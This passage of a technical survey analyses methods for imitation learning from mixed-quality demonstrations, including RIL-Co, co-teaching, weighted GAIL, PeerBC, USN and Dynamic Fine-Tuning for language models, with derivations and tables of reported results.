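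α − λ − (1 − λ)κ

As the policy gets worse, κ falls and the factor rises. If α is greater than λ, the factor becomes positive again before κ reaches 0, and the classifiers can recover. If α is less than λ, the factor stays negative even at κ = 0, and the labels stay reversed.

RIL-Co thus needs λ to be greater than 1 − α, so that correct labels stay correct for a perfect learner, and less than α, so that it can recover from reversed labels. Both conditions can hold only if α is above 0.5, so RIL-Co needs the majority assumption. λ = 0.5 is the only value that meets both conditions for every expert majority, however small, which is a better argument for it than the one in the paper.

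When experts are the minority, the outcome depends on how training starts. If the untrained learner resembles the non-experts and the first pseudo-labels are random, the factor is (1 − λ)α. This is positive for any expert share above zero, so the first classifiers tend to be right. With accurate pseudo-labels and a large enough λ, the learner could in principle reach the expert's policy from a minority of good data. But if the labels become reversed, nothing in the method corrects them.

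### A competent but mediocre demonstrator

The untrained learner may not resemble the non-experts. In a walking task, for example, the non-experts might walk steadily but slowly, while an untrained learner falls over. The learner's behaviour is then a third kind, absent from the demonstrations, and the lemma no longer applies.

For a flexible classifier, one can work out the result for each pair separately. If a pair has density p₊ among the demonstrations and p₋ among the comparison pairs, it contributes half of

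p₊ ℓ(g) + p₋ ℓ(−g) = (p₊ − p₋) ℓ(g) + c p₋

to the risk. The best score is therefore positive wherever p₊ is greater than p₋, and negative wherever it is smaller.

Suppose that experts, slow walkers and the falling learner have no pairs in common. With λ = 0.5, half of the comparison pairs come from the learner and half are pseudo-labelled demonstrations. The table gives each group's share of the demonstrations, followed by its share of the comparison pairs:

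| Expert share | Pairs pseudo-labelled as non-expert | Expert shares | Slow walkers' shares | Next classifier's low scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Slow walkers | 60% and 0% | 40% and 50% | Slow walkers |
| 60% | Experts | 60% and 50% | 40% and 0% | Neither group |
| 40% | Slow walkers | 40% and 0% | 60% and 50% | Neither group |
| 40% | Experts | 40% and 50% | 60% and 0% | Experts |

Only the correct pseudo-labels are self-sustaining when experts are the majority, and only the reversed ones are when slow walkers are the majority, in which case the reward favors slow walking. With λ above 0.6, both the correct and the reversed labels would be self-sustaining when slow walkers are the majority.

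At the start, the learner falls and resembles neither group, so the classifiers are unlikely to give either group a low score. The learner may then walk slowly before it reaches the expert's gait, which can help because slow walking now appears among the comparison pairs. If slow walkers supply 60% of the demonstrations and the pseudo-labels are random, the best classifier gives slow walking a low score once it makes up more than 60% of the learner's behaviour. If the pseudo-labels then become correct, the low score lasts until slow walking falls below 20%, the same limit as κ = 0.8 in the two-group case. The result therefore depends on which behaviour the learner finds first and how quickly the classifiers react.

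Wang, Du and Xu (2023) rely on a similar starting point in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They treat the demonstrations as unlabelled, assume that some of them match the learner's current behaviour, and train the learner to imitate the rest. They argue that early in training the matching demonstrations are the relatively bad ones, so the learner imitates the good ones. This argument also fails if the bad demonstrations show a competent policy that no beginner resembles.

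### The original experiments

Tangkaratt and colleagues tested RIL-Co on four locomotion tasks in PyBullet, another physics simulator. For each task they trained a policy by reinforcement learning with the true reward and saved six snapshots at different stages. The best snapshot served as the expert, and the other five supplied the non-expert data:

| Task | Expert's return | Returns of the five non-expert snapshots |
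|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,500 | 1,300, 1,000, 700, −1,100, −1,000 |
| Hopper | 2,300 | 1,100, 1,000, 900, 600, 0 |
| Walker2d | 2,700 | 800, 600, 700, 100, 0 |
| Ant | 3,500 | 1,400, 1,000, 700, 400, 0 |

Every dataset contained 10,000 expert pairs and between 0 and 7,500 non-expert pairs. The paper labels the noise rates 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, but the true non-expert shares were 0%, 9%, 20%, 33% and 43%. Experts therefore always supplied at least 57% of the data. Each policy learned from 20 million simulator steps, and the results are averages over five runs.

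RIL-Co had the highest returns at the three highest noise rates. The comparison methods were BC, three variants of GAIL, another adversarial method called FAIRL, and VILD, which assumes that non-experts are experts with Gaussian noise added to their actions. These methods performed worse as the share of non-expert data grew. RIL-Co also needed fewer simulator steps than the other methods at the highest noise rate.

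On clean data, GAIL tended to do slightly better than RIL-Co. Tangkaratt and colleagues suggest that co-pseudo-labeling introduces a bias, and that starting with λ = 0 and raising it gradually to 0.5 might avoid the drop in performance. The lemma's algebra supports this explanation. If all the demonstrations come from the expert, every pseudo-label is wrong, so α and η are both 1. At λ = 0.5 the factor is then (1 − κ)/2, half its value without pseudo-labels, so the wrong pseudo-labels weaken the signal without reversing it.

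In ablations, replacing the symmetric active-passive loss with the logistic loss made RIL-Co less robust, and so did using a single classifier that labelled its own data. Removing the pseudo-labels entirely, which leaves GAIL with the active-passive loss, also reduced performance on noisy data.

The choice of symmetric loss mattered too. GAIL with the unhinged loss, 1 − z, did very poorly on Walker2d and Ant even with clean demonstrations. This loss is symmetric but has no lower bound, and Tangkaratt and colleagues suspect it led the discriminator to produce extremely large scores.

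Another test on Ant used the kind of noise that VILD assumes. The dataset again had 10,000 expert pairs and 7,500 non-expert pairs, but the non-expert actions were now the expert's actions plus Gaussian noise of varying strength. VILD did much better than it had with the snapshots, and RIL-Co did about as well by the end of training. The other methods did worse than both.

These datasets suited RIL-Co in other ways besides having an expert majority. The non-expert snapshots came from the same reinforcement learning algorithm that trained the learner, so the learner probably passed through similar behaviour, as the mixture assumption requires. The non-expert data also came from five different snapshots. If they contributed equally, each supplied at most 9% of any dataset, while the expert supplied at least 57%. A single mediocre policy with a 43% share would have been a harder test, even with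 an expert majority.

### Later tests

RIL-Co has performed much worse as a baseline in later work by other groups. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Good Better Best*, trained it on recordings of experts whose actions they had perturbed with Gaussian noise at many strengths. RIL-Co failed to learn the expert's policy on HalfCheetah. It reached expert level on Humanoid, a two-legged robot with many joints, but its performance varied widely between runs during training.

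Yuan and colleagues attribute the failure on HalfCheetah to the lack of an expert majority, and suspect that misleading pseudo-labels caused the instability on Humanoid. The first explanation is hard to confirm from their data, since they describe the HalfCheetah demonstrations as fairly balanced in quality, while low-return demonstrations dominated on Hopper and Walker2d. With so many noise strengths, it is also unclear which demonstrations should count as expert.

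*RILe* (Albaba, Christen and colleagues, 2024) reports that RIL-Co achieved a return of only 576 on Humanoid with clean demonstrations, compared with 5,709 for GAIL, and between 491 and 505 with noise added to the expert's actions or states. These figures are weak evidence about robustness, because RIL-Co had not learned the task even from clean demonstrations. Two other baselines, IC-GAIL and IQ-Learn, also scored close to or below 600 on clean data. Since Yuan and colleagues did get RIL-Co to expert level on Humanoid, the implementation or settings may explain its low return here.

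*Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) tested expert shares of 25%, 50% and 75%, so experts were a minority in one setting. Its own method, which builds on the confidence scores of 2IWIL, beat all six comparison methods, including RIL-Co, by a wide margin at every share. But the learners had only about 100 state-action pairs, compared with at least 10,000 in the original experiments. RIL-Co also must split its data in two, so the small dataset may have hurt it as much as the low expert share.

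The most informative test so far is the one by Pan and colleagues. They combined data from six simulated demonstrators, each a mixture of the same two policies: a fully trained expert and a single early checkpoint. The average expert share was 50% in one experiment and 10% in the other. The table shows mean returns over five random seeds:

| Task | Expert policy | Non-expert policy | GAIL, 50% expert | RIL-Co, 50% expert | GAIL, 10% expert | RIL-Co, 10% expert |
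|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,766 | 1,266 | 1,387 | 102 | 1,440 | 2 |
| HalfCheetah | 15,948 | 4,030 | 3,036 | 1,632 | 3,163 | 964 |
| Swimmer | 340 | 42 | 77 | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| Walker2d | 5,639 | 554 | 949 | 1,187 | 738 | 1,140 |

RIL-Co did worse than GAIL on three of the four tasks at 50% and on two at 10%, and it never came close to the expert. Pan and colleagues explain that RIL-Co's majority assumption did not hold, and that using two classifiers only partly prevents overconfidence. Once wrong pseudo-labels start to accumulate, they keep making the classifier worse.

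An expert share of 50% alone does not explain such low returns. With accurate pseudo-labels and λ = 0.5, the lemma's factor would stay positive until the learner matched the expert. Even with 10% of the pseudo-labels wrong, it would stay positive up to κ = 0.9. So either the pseudo-labels were much less accurate than that, or training failed for another reason.

Learning the non-expert policy instead of the expert's does not explain RIL-Co's results on Ant and HalfCheetah either. The non-expert policy would have earned about 1,266 on Ant, whereas RIL-Co earned 102 and 2 in the two experiments. GAIL trained only on the expert pairs scored more than 5,500 on Ant in both, so the environment and the reinforcement learning worked. But Pan and colleagues used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the original RIL-Co and added a regulariser to all the methods that learn in the simulator.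 The comparison includes no run of RIL-Co on the expert pairs alone, so one cannot tell how much of its failure came from these changes and how much from the mixed demonstrations.

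## Weights and labels from a second learner

A learner that selects its own training data can keep reinforcing an early mistake. In the 60/40 state, where experts choose A, suppose the learner trains only on the 60% of recorded actions that it finds most likely. If it starts out preferring A, it keeps every A, drops every B and soon always chooses A. If it starts out preferring B, it keeps every B, which is 40% of the data, and fills the remaining places with a third of the A's. Two thirds of its training data are then B, so it still prefers B and makes the same selection in the next round. Plain BC would have reached 60% A from either start.

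Own-likelihood weighting is gentler than selecting and would still lead to A from either start. But it also gives a high weight to any bad action that the network has memorised, which is why BCND splits the data among an ensemble. Other methods grade the demonstrations with a second learner, which may not have memorised the same bad actions.

### Two views of the same example

The idea comes from Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*. They wanted to recognise the home pages of university courses with very few labelled examples. Each page has two views, the words on the page and the words in links that point to it. Co-training fits one classifier to each view. In every round, each classifier labels the pages it is most confident about, and both then train on the enlarged set.

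Training began with 12 labelled pages and about 780 unlabelled ones. After 30 rounds, the two classifiers combined had an error rate of 5.0%, compared with 11.1% when trained on the 12 labelled pages alone. The page classifier's error rate fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, but the link classifier's fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%.

Their theorem assumes that each view is enough to classify a page, and that the two views are independent once the class is known. A weak rule based on one view can then supply noisy labels for learning from the other, because within each class the rule's errors are independent of that other view. Suppose 22% of pages are course pages, the word "handouts" appears on 10% of all pages, and 60% of those are course pages. The rule "handouts means course page" misses 73% of course pages and wrongly accepts 5% of the others. These two error rates add up to less than 1, which is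 the only condition the proof places on the rule. The second classifier must also belong to a class of classifiers that can be learned from randomly mislabelled examples.

The weak rule is necessary because, as Blum and Mitchell note, under their assumptions the unlabelled data fit the correct classifier and its opposite equally well.

Demonstrations rarely provide two such views. A robot with a camera and a sonar has two views of each *state* but only one record of the demonstrator's action, so if that action was a mistake, both learners receive it.

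### Exchanging low-loss examples

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, dropped the two views. Their two networks see the same data and differ only in their random starting parameters. For each small batch of labelled images, training proceeds as follows:

1. Each network computes its loss on every example.
2. Each network selects the examples with the lowest loss.
3. Each network updates its parameters on the examples that the *other* network selected.

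At first the networks keep the whole batch. Over ten passes through the data, the fraction they drop rises to the noise rate, which Han and colleagues assume is known.

A low BC loss means a high likelihood, so co-teaching applied to demonstrations would closely resemble own-likelihood weighting, with weights of 0 or 1 set by the other learner's likelihood.

Han and colleagues compared co-teaching with MentorNet, in a version where a single network selects its own low-loss examples. The table gives test accuracies on CIFAR-10:

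| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | One network (MentorNet) | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, uniform | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| 50%, uniform | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| 45%, all to one other class | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

With uniform noise, selection brought most of the improvement, and exchanging the selections added less than three percentage points. The exchange added 14 points when 45% of each class had the same wrong label. With a 55/45 split, a network can easily start by favoring the wrong label, so a second network's selections help more.

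The method's accuracy depends on how much of each batch the networks drop. On handwritten digits with 45% of labels changed to one other class, accuracy was 88% when they dropped 45%, 98% at 56%, and 69% at 68%. Han and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee, and they write that no method can learn from this kind of noise above 50% without further assumptions.

### What a low loss indicates

Selecting by loss works only if a low loss means a correct label. Han and colleagues rely on the observation that deep networks fit regular patterns in the first passes through the data and memorise irregular examples later. Scattered wrong labels are irregular, so their loss stays high for a while. *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise* (2021) also states that the classifier must already be reliable. It reports that training both networks to convergence before the exchange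 began, with a regulariser used throughout, was more stable than tuning the schedule for dropping examples.

A mediocre habit is also a regular pattern. If many operators approach an object in the same slow way, a network learns this about as early as the skilled approach, and earlier if the slow way is more common or simpler. The loss measures how predictable an action is, so poor but predictable actions can also have a low loss.

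Selecting samples across a whole batch creates another problem for imitation. In a state where experts divide evenly among three good actions, even a perfectly fitted policy has a loss of log 3 ≈ 1.10 on each. The same policy has a loss of only 0.11 on a bad action that 90% of demonstrators take in some other state, so a low-loss filter would drop the good actions first.

### Weights from a discriminator and a policy

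GAIL already trains two networks, so one can use both to grade the demonstrations. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, do this in a method called weighted GAIL. It needs unlabelled demonstrations and a simulator. The discriminator's output D(s,a) is the probability that a pair came from the learner, and each demonstrated pair has a weight w in its objective:

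maximise over D:  E_learner[ log D(s,a) ] + E_demonstrations[ w(s,a) log(1 − D(s,a)) ]

The policy trains as in GAIL, but it imitates the reweighted demonstrations instead of the original ones. The derivation of w has four steps:

1. Let A(s,a) be the advantage of an action, meaning how much more return it leads to than the demonstrators' average from that state. The policy that gains the most advantage, minus a penalty β for its KL divergence from the demonstrators, is proportional to p_D(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/β). The ideal weight is therefore w = exp(A/β).
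2. If the learner and the demonstrators visit the same states equally often, the best discriminator is D* = π_θ / (π_θ + w p_D).
3. The rewards are unknown, so A is too. Wang, Xu and colleagues replace it with log p_D(a|s), citing earlier work on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. This gives p_D = exp(A) = w^β.
4. Substituting w^β for p_D in D* and solving for w gives the formula:

w(s,a) = [ (1/D*(s,a) − 1) π_θ(a|s) ]^(1/(β+1))

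Training starts with all weights at 1 to bring the two sets of states closer together. The algorithm then alternates between computing the weights and training both networks. It stops updating the weights early because the discriminator is closest to optimal while it can still easily distinguish the learner from the demonstrators.

The third step determines what the method can learn. With an optimal discriminator, the learner's probability cancels out of the formula, which leaves w = p_D^(1/β). The policy to imitate is then proportional to p_D^(1 + 1/β). This is the power rule again, with β = 1 corresponding to two rounds of BCND with a flexible policy and β = 1/4 to five. Wang, Xu and colleagues describe the result as a lower-temperature version of the demonstrators' policy.

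They also prove that weighting by the true advantage gives a policy at least as good as the demonstrators'. After the substitution, this guarantee holds only where more frequent actions are also better. They expect good demonstrations to cluster and mistakes to differ from one another, which is close to the dominant-mode assumption.

### Tests of weighted GAIL

In the main test, half of the demonstrations came from a fully trained policy and half from an early checkpoint of the same training run. The scores are the distances that the simulated robots travelled, with five random seeds:

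| Task | Weighted GAIL | GAIL | 2IWIL (uses confidence scores) | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 182.0 | 113.6 | 130.1 | 177.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 190.2 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 195.8 |
| Walker2d | 18.1 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 24.7 |
| Hopper | 14.5 | 11.8 | 17.5 | 18.6 |

The weights followed quality closely. With equal amounts of data from three checkpoints on Ant, the average weights were 0.007 for the worst, 0.141 for the middle one and 0.587 for the best. The best policy supplied only a third of the data, so its high weight cannot be the result of supplying the majority. A more likely reason is that policies often become less random during reinforcement learning, which would give the best policy's actions the highest density. Human experts do not necessarily differ from novices in this way.

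Using 1/D alone as the weight gave a score of 155.9 on Ant, so including the policy's probability helped. Weighted GAIL and GAIL both broke down when experts supplied one eighth or less of the Ant data. Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested five Atari games and report only minor gains over GAIL in four of them. In Pong, for example, weighted GAIL scored −6.0 and GAIL −6.7, while the expert scored 21.

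The 2026 comparison by Pan and colleagues, in which RIL-Co did badly, also included weighted GAIL. With an expert share of 50%, weighted GAIL's returns were 1,744 on Ant, 4,336 on HalfCheetah, 116 on Swimmer and 665 on Walker2d. It beat GAIL on the first three, but all four returns were much closer to the non-expert policy's than to the expert's. With an expert share of 10%, weighted GAIL's returns were 972, 3,976, 49 and 704, in the same order.

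Pan and colleagues blame the assumption of a near-optimal discriminator, which unstable adversarial training can violate. The way they trained their demonstrators may also have mattered. They used soft actor-critic, which rewards randomness throughout training, so the expert's actions may have been hardly more concentrated than the non-expert's. Weighted GAIL would then have had little basis for telling the two apart at an expert share of 50%, and would have favoured the non-expert's policy at 10%.

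### Agreement beyond chance

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision*, treat the demonstrator as an unreliable peer and subtract the agreement that would arise by chance. Their version of BC, PeerBC, adapts a loss for noisy labels called peer loss:

maximise over θ:  E[ log π_θ(aᵢ|sᵢ) ] − ξ E[ log π_θ(aₖ|sⱼ) ]

The first term is BC. The second pairs a random state sⱼ with an action aₖ recorded at another random moment, and ξ sets the strength of this penalty. The method needs only the demonstrations, not the noise rate.

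Their toy example has four states with recorded actions 1, 1, 1 and 0. A policy that reproduces all four would match randomly drawn recorded actions with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so at ξ = 1 its score is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. A policy that always chooses 1 matches 75% of both the recorded actions and the randomly drawn ones, so its score is zero.

If one counts agreements like this, instead of log-likelihoods, a flexible policy does best by choosing the action with the largest

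p_D(a|s) − ξ p_D(a)

where p_D(a) is the action's share of the whole dataset. The skilled action therefore need not be the dominant mode. Suppose a car should turn in half of the states and go straight in the others. Demonstrators never turn wrongly, but they miss 60% of the turns. In the states that call for a turn, turning makes up 40% of the recorded actions, compared with 20% of the whole dataset. At ξ = 1, its score is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, while going straight scores 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. PeerBC would learn to turn, whereas own-likelihood weighting would learn to go straight everywhere.

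Wang, Guo and colleagues prove such a result for two actions. The error rate of the learned policy goes to zero with enough data if the two noise rates (here 60% and 0%) add up to less than 100%. The theorem assumes that the expert always takes the same action in a given state and that the noise depends only on which action is correct.

If the noise varies between states, the penalty can make the learner prefer a mistake. Suppose 55% of demonstrators correctly go straight at a junction and 45% wrongly turn left, while straight makes up 80% of the whole dataset and left 10%. Going straight then scores 0.55 − 0.80 = −0.25 and turning left scores 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35, so the learner turns left. Subtracting chance agreement discounts actions that are common across the dataset, but not mistakes that are common only in particular situations.

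In the experiments, the demonstrator was an Atari agent whose training had stopped at roughly 70–90% of its final performance. The scores are averages over three seeds:

| Policy | Pong | Boxing | Enduro | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 15.1 | 67.5 | 150 | 21.9 |
| BC | 14.7 | 56.2 | 139 | 22.0 |
| PeerBC, ξ = 0.2 | 18.8 | 67.2 | 178 | 22.5 |
| PeerBC, ξ = 0.5 | 16.6 | 75.6 | 231 | 22.4 |
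| PeerBC, ξ = 1 | 16.7 | 69.7 | 230 | 8.9 |
| Fully trained agent | 20.9 | 89.3 | 390 | 33.3 |

With a suitable ξ, PeerBC beat its demonstrator in every game. The collapse in Freeway at ξ = 1 fits the analysis above, because the player is crossing a road and should move up most of the time. Wang, Guo and colleagues also suggest that their penalty may help by discouraging random policies. Low-temperature sampling also makes a policy less random, so part of the gain may not require peer loss.

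### Two policies that supervise each other

Wang, Guo and colleagues also apply the penalty to a pair of policies, in a method called PeerCT. Each policy sees only part of the state, much as each learner in co-training sees one view of the data. One policy acts, and the other records what it would have done in the same situations. The first then learns from its rewards and from how often it agrees with those recorded actions, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The two policies also swap roles.

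In the game Breakout, policies trained separately on the two views scored 148 and 138. CoPiEr, an earlier method for training two policies together, lowered the scores to 108 and 83, while PeerCT raised them to 264 and 269. So a learner can do worse if it follows another learner's advice too readily. But both policies received the game's true rewards, so the experiment does not show that two policies could correct each other from demonstrations alone.

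### Suspicion without a second learner

USN, the method of Yu and colleagues, works with a single model that grades itself. Its name stands for uncertainty-aware sample selection with negative learning. The input is a set of demonstrations with discrete actions, some of them wrong. For each batch of B pairs, the BC version takes these steps:

1. Compute the BC loss on every pair.
2. Estimate the model's uncertainty U by its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy on the recorded actions.
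3. Select the B × (1 − U) pairs with the highest loss as suspicious.
4. For each suspicious pair, draw a random action ā *other* than the recorded one, and add the loss −log(1 − π_θ(ā|s)), which lowers the probability of ā.
5. Update the model on the sum of both losses.

USN does not lower the probability of the suspicious action itself. If the recorded action is wrong and there are four actions, ā is the correct one a third of the time. Yu and colleagues found that the calibration error rises with the noise rate, so the selection rule marks fewer pairs as suspicious when more of them are wrong.

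With unlimited data and a flexible policy, negative learning doesn't remove copied errors. If U is zero, every pair counts as suspicious, and ā is a given action a with probability (1 − p_D(a|s))/(|A| − 1). The combined loss then has its minimum at π = p_D, exactly as in BC. If the selection includes only the wrong actions, the policy becomes less certain. For example, if there are four actions and the correct one makes up 60% of the data and the others 13.3% each, the policy's probability of choosing the correct action falls to about 55%. Negative learning more likely helps by slowing memorisation when data is limited.

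That help was large in Yu and colleagues' test on LunarLander, a simulated landing task with four actions. They recorded 50,000 steps from a trained agent and then changed some of the actions, with an error rate that varied from state to state. The average returns over five seeds were:

| Average noise rate | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 189 | 114 | 2 | −160 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | −13 | −240 | −466 | −631 |
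| BC with USN | 244 | 205 | 232 | 196 |

Generalised cross-entropy, which weights each action by a power of the learner's own likelihood, did far worse than BC. With uniform noise, its return was −561 at a noise rate of 10% and −252 at 30%. Noise alone cannot explain why the return was lower with cleaner data. The small weights may have left the policy undertrained after its 20 passes through the data, as happened with mean absolute error on images.

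Yu and colleagues also added USN to the discriminator of GAIL and tested the combination on three Atari games, with one recorded episode per game. In Q*bert, with half of the actions replaced uniformly at random, GAIL scored 6,555 without USN and 13,481 with it. Their approach assumes that most labels are correct, which was mostly true in the tests.

### Independent and shared mistakes

Suppose two learners exchange their selections in the example from the start of this section, each still keeping 60% of the recorded actions in every state. If both prefer the more common action, they pass on only that action and soon always choose it. If both prefer the rarer action, the selections they exchange keep them both preferring it.

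If the two learners disagree, the one that prefers the common action passes on only that action. The other passes on a mixture that is one-third the common action. If the training steps are small and the starting probabilities are equally far from one half, the pull towards the common action is stronger, and both learners end up choosing it.

Suppose random initialisation makes each learner prefer the rarer action in 20% of states, independently of the other. A pair then fails to reach the common action only where both started wrong, in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of states. The table shows how often the skilled action wins:

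| Recorded actions in the state | One learner | Two learners |
|---|---|---|
| 60% skilled, 40% mediocre | 80% | 96% |
| 40% skilled, 60% mediocre | 20% | 4% |

The second learner corrects most mistakes caused by initialisation. But where the mediocre action is more common than the skilled one, both learners prefer it because of the data they share. The exchange then removes most of the cases in which a single learner would have found the skilled action by luck.

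## Weighting tokens by the model's own probability in language model fine-tuning

The learners described so far started from random parameters, so their probabilities reflected only the demonstrations. A language model has already trained on a large amount of text before fine-tuning, so weights based on its own likelihood also reflect that text.

### Each token as an action

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train a pretrained model on example responses from people or stronger models. SFT is behavioral cloning (BC) where the state is the prompt plus the response so far, the action is the next token, and each example response is a demonstration. The loss on a response is the sum of the BC losses on its tokens.

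States almost never repeat in this setting. A prompt followed by two hundred tokens of a response probably occurs only once in the dataset, so only one next token is demonstrated in that state. A perfectly flexible policy would memorise that token, with or without own-likelihood weighting. What a real model learns depends on how it generalises between similar contexts and how far training moves it from its starting point.

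### The argument for DFT

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derive Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own responses y to a prompt x, and the gradient is the average of r(x,y) ∇log π_θ(y|x), where r is the reward. The SFT gradient for a demonstrated response y* can take the same form:

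∇log π_θ(y*|x) = E_{y∼π_θ} [ (1[y = y*] / π_θ(y|x)) ∇log π_θ(y|x) ]

The indicator 1[y = y*] equals 1 if the sampled response matches the demonstration exactly, and 0 otherwise. SFT therefore looks like reinforcement learning in which the reward for exact copying is multiplied by 1/π. Wu, Zhou and colleagues argue that 1/π becomes very large for improbable responses, which makes training unstable and leads the model to overfit rare examples.

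DFT cancels the factor by multiplying the loss by π. The whole response would have a tiny probability (about 10⁻⁴⁸ for 500 tokens at 80% each), so DFT weights each token yₜ by its own probability:

L_DFT = −Σₜ sg[ π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ] log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

The stop-gradient operator sg treats the weight as a constant, so each token's gradient equals that of the symmetric loss 1 − π. In a test on a small mathematics model, average accuracy was 15.9% before training, 15.8% after training with weights based on the probability of the whole response, and 31.6% after training with each token weighted by its own probability.

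Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, point out a gap in the instability argument. The factor 1/π appears inside an average over the model's own samples, and a response with probability π makes up only a fraction π of those samples. A weight of 100 on a response that occurs 1% of the time therefore averages out to 1. SFT trains on the demonstrated token directly, and the gradient on that token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) has size 1 − π, which never exceeds 1. DFT therefore changes how much each token counts relative to the others, rather than stopping this gradient from exploding.

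Wu, Zhou and colleagues compare DFT to BCND and note that DFT's weight changes as the model trains instead of coming from a frozen policy, as BCND's does. The more important difference is that BCND's first weights come from a policy trained only on the demonstrations, while DFT's come from a model that has not yet trained on them.

### Agreement with pretraining

A high weight in DFT initially means that the demonstrated token agrees with pretraining. Suppose every demonstrator continues a sentence with the correct technical term, to which the pretrained model gives a probability of only 1%. A more familiar but wrong word has the other 99%. In another context, the model gives the demonstrated token 50%. The logit gradients for the two demonstrated tokens are:

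| Probability of the demonstrated token | SFT: 1 − π | DFT: π(1 − π) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |

SFT pushes the technical term up twice as hard as the half-known token, while DFT pushes it 1/25 as hard. Small weights slow learning, as they did with mean absolute error on images. If the term starts at 0.01%, DFT needs about 980 times as many small logit steps as SFT to raise it to 50%. BCND would have given the term a high weight after its first round, because every demonstrator used it.

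Under DFT, the term's own gradient still raises its probability. But all contexts share the model's parameters, so updates from heavily weighted tokens can lower that probability by more than the term's small gradient raises it. Fine-tuning also usually stops after one or a few passes through the data. A token that reflects skill but starts out improbable can therefore remain improbable even if every demonstrator chooses it.

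The same inertia can protect a model from poor demonstrations. Suppose the pretrained model gives the skilled token 90% probability, but 60% of demonstrators use a mediocre alternative. SFT pulls the skilled token's logit down with an average gradient of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. DFT's gradient is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.018, about 28 times smaller. Both methods would eventually make the mediocre token more likely than the skilled one, but a short DFT run barely changes the model. The best argument for the rule is that pretraining can supply information about quality that unlabelled demonstrations lack.

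### The first results

Wu, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of mathematics problems with worked solutions. They tested the models on five sets of mathematics problems, sampling 16 answers per problem. The average accuracies were:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
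| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |

DFT beat SFT on the 1.5B model at all four learning rates tested, so a poorly chosen rate for SFT does not explain the gap. DFT also helped with code. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 62.2% before fine-tuning, 54.9% after SFT and 67.7% after DFT.

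They found the opposite on Natural Questions, a dataset of factual questions from real users. SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, but DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu, Zhou and colleagues explain that DFT reinforces what the model already favors, which does not help when the model lacks the facts.

Part of the mathematics gain may come from sampling fewer improbable tokens instead of from better knowledge. The tests sampled at a temperature of 1, so a single improbable token could spoil a long solution. If each of 300 tokens had a 0.5% chance of doing so, only 22% of solutions would be unspoiled, compared with 74% at a 0.1% chance. Weighting tokens by the model's own probability concentrates probability much as a lower temperature does. Wu, Zhou and colleagues observed that DFT pushed token probabilities towards both extremes, while SFT mainly raised the lowest ones. The main comparison does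 not include the SFT model at a lower temperature, so it does not show how much of the gain requires DFT.

Another of their experiments also suggests sharpening. They sampled four answers to each of 100,000 problems from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and trained the same model on the roughly 140,000 correct ones. Accuracy was 24.0% with ordinary training and 35.4% with DFT, compared with 32.0% for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The model had written the demonstrations and their final answers were correct, so DFT could hardly have gained by rejecting other people's mistakes. It may still have gained by giving less weight to clumsy steps within correct solutions.

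### Strong, middling and weak priors

In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested when the rule helps. In three domains, they compared SFT with training on the loss 1 − π, which has the same gradient as DFT. They measured how well pretraining had prepared a model by the average probability it gave to the tokens of the training responses before fine-tuning. This average was about 0.8 for mathematics, 0.5 to 0.6 for medical questions and 0.01 to 0.07 for puzzles in which the model must read words drawn with keyboard characters.

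LLaMA-3.1-8B took part in all three domains:

| Domain | Average probability before training | Score before training | SFT | Loss 1 − π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (accuracy) | about 0.8 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medicine (accuracy) | 0.53 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles (similarity to the right answer, out of 100) | 0.01 | 30.2 | 43.6 | 10.2 |

The other models gave the same ordering in mathematics and puzzles, but in medicine the differences were small and went in either direction. The loss 1 − π failed most strikingly with Qwen2.5-7B on the puzzles, where the model solved 35.2% after SFT and none after training with 1 − π. In a more practical test on seven low-resource languages, including Yoruba and Zulu, SFT raised the average score of LLaMA-3.1-8B from 7.1% to 16.1%, while the loss 1 − π raised it to 11.5%.

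Li, Qiu and colleagues also decoded differently across the domains, sampling at a temperature of 1 in mathematics and always taking the most probable token in medicine and puzzles. Sharper probabilities could have helped directly only in mathematics, so the contrast between mathematics and medicine is harder to interpret. The difference in decoding cannot explain why the loss 1 − π failed on the puzzles.

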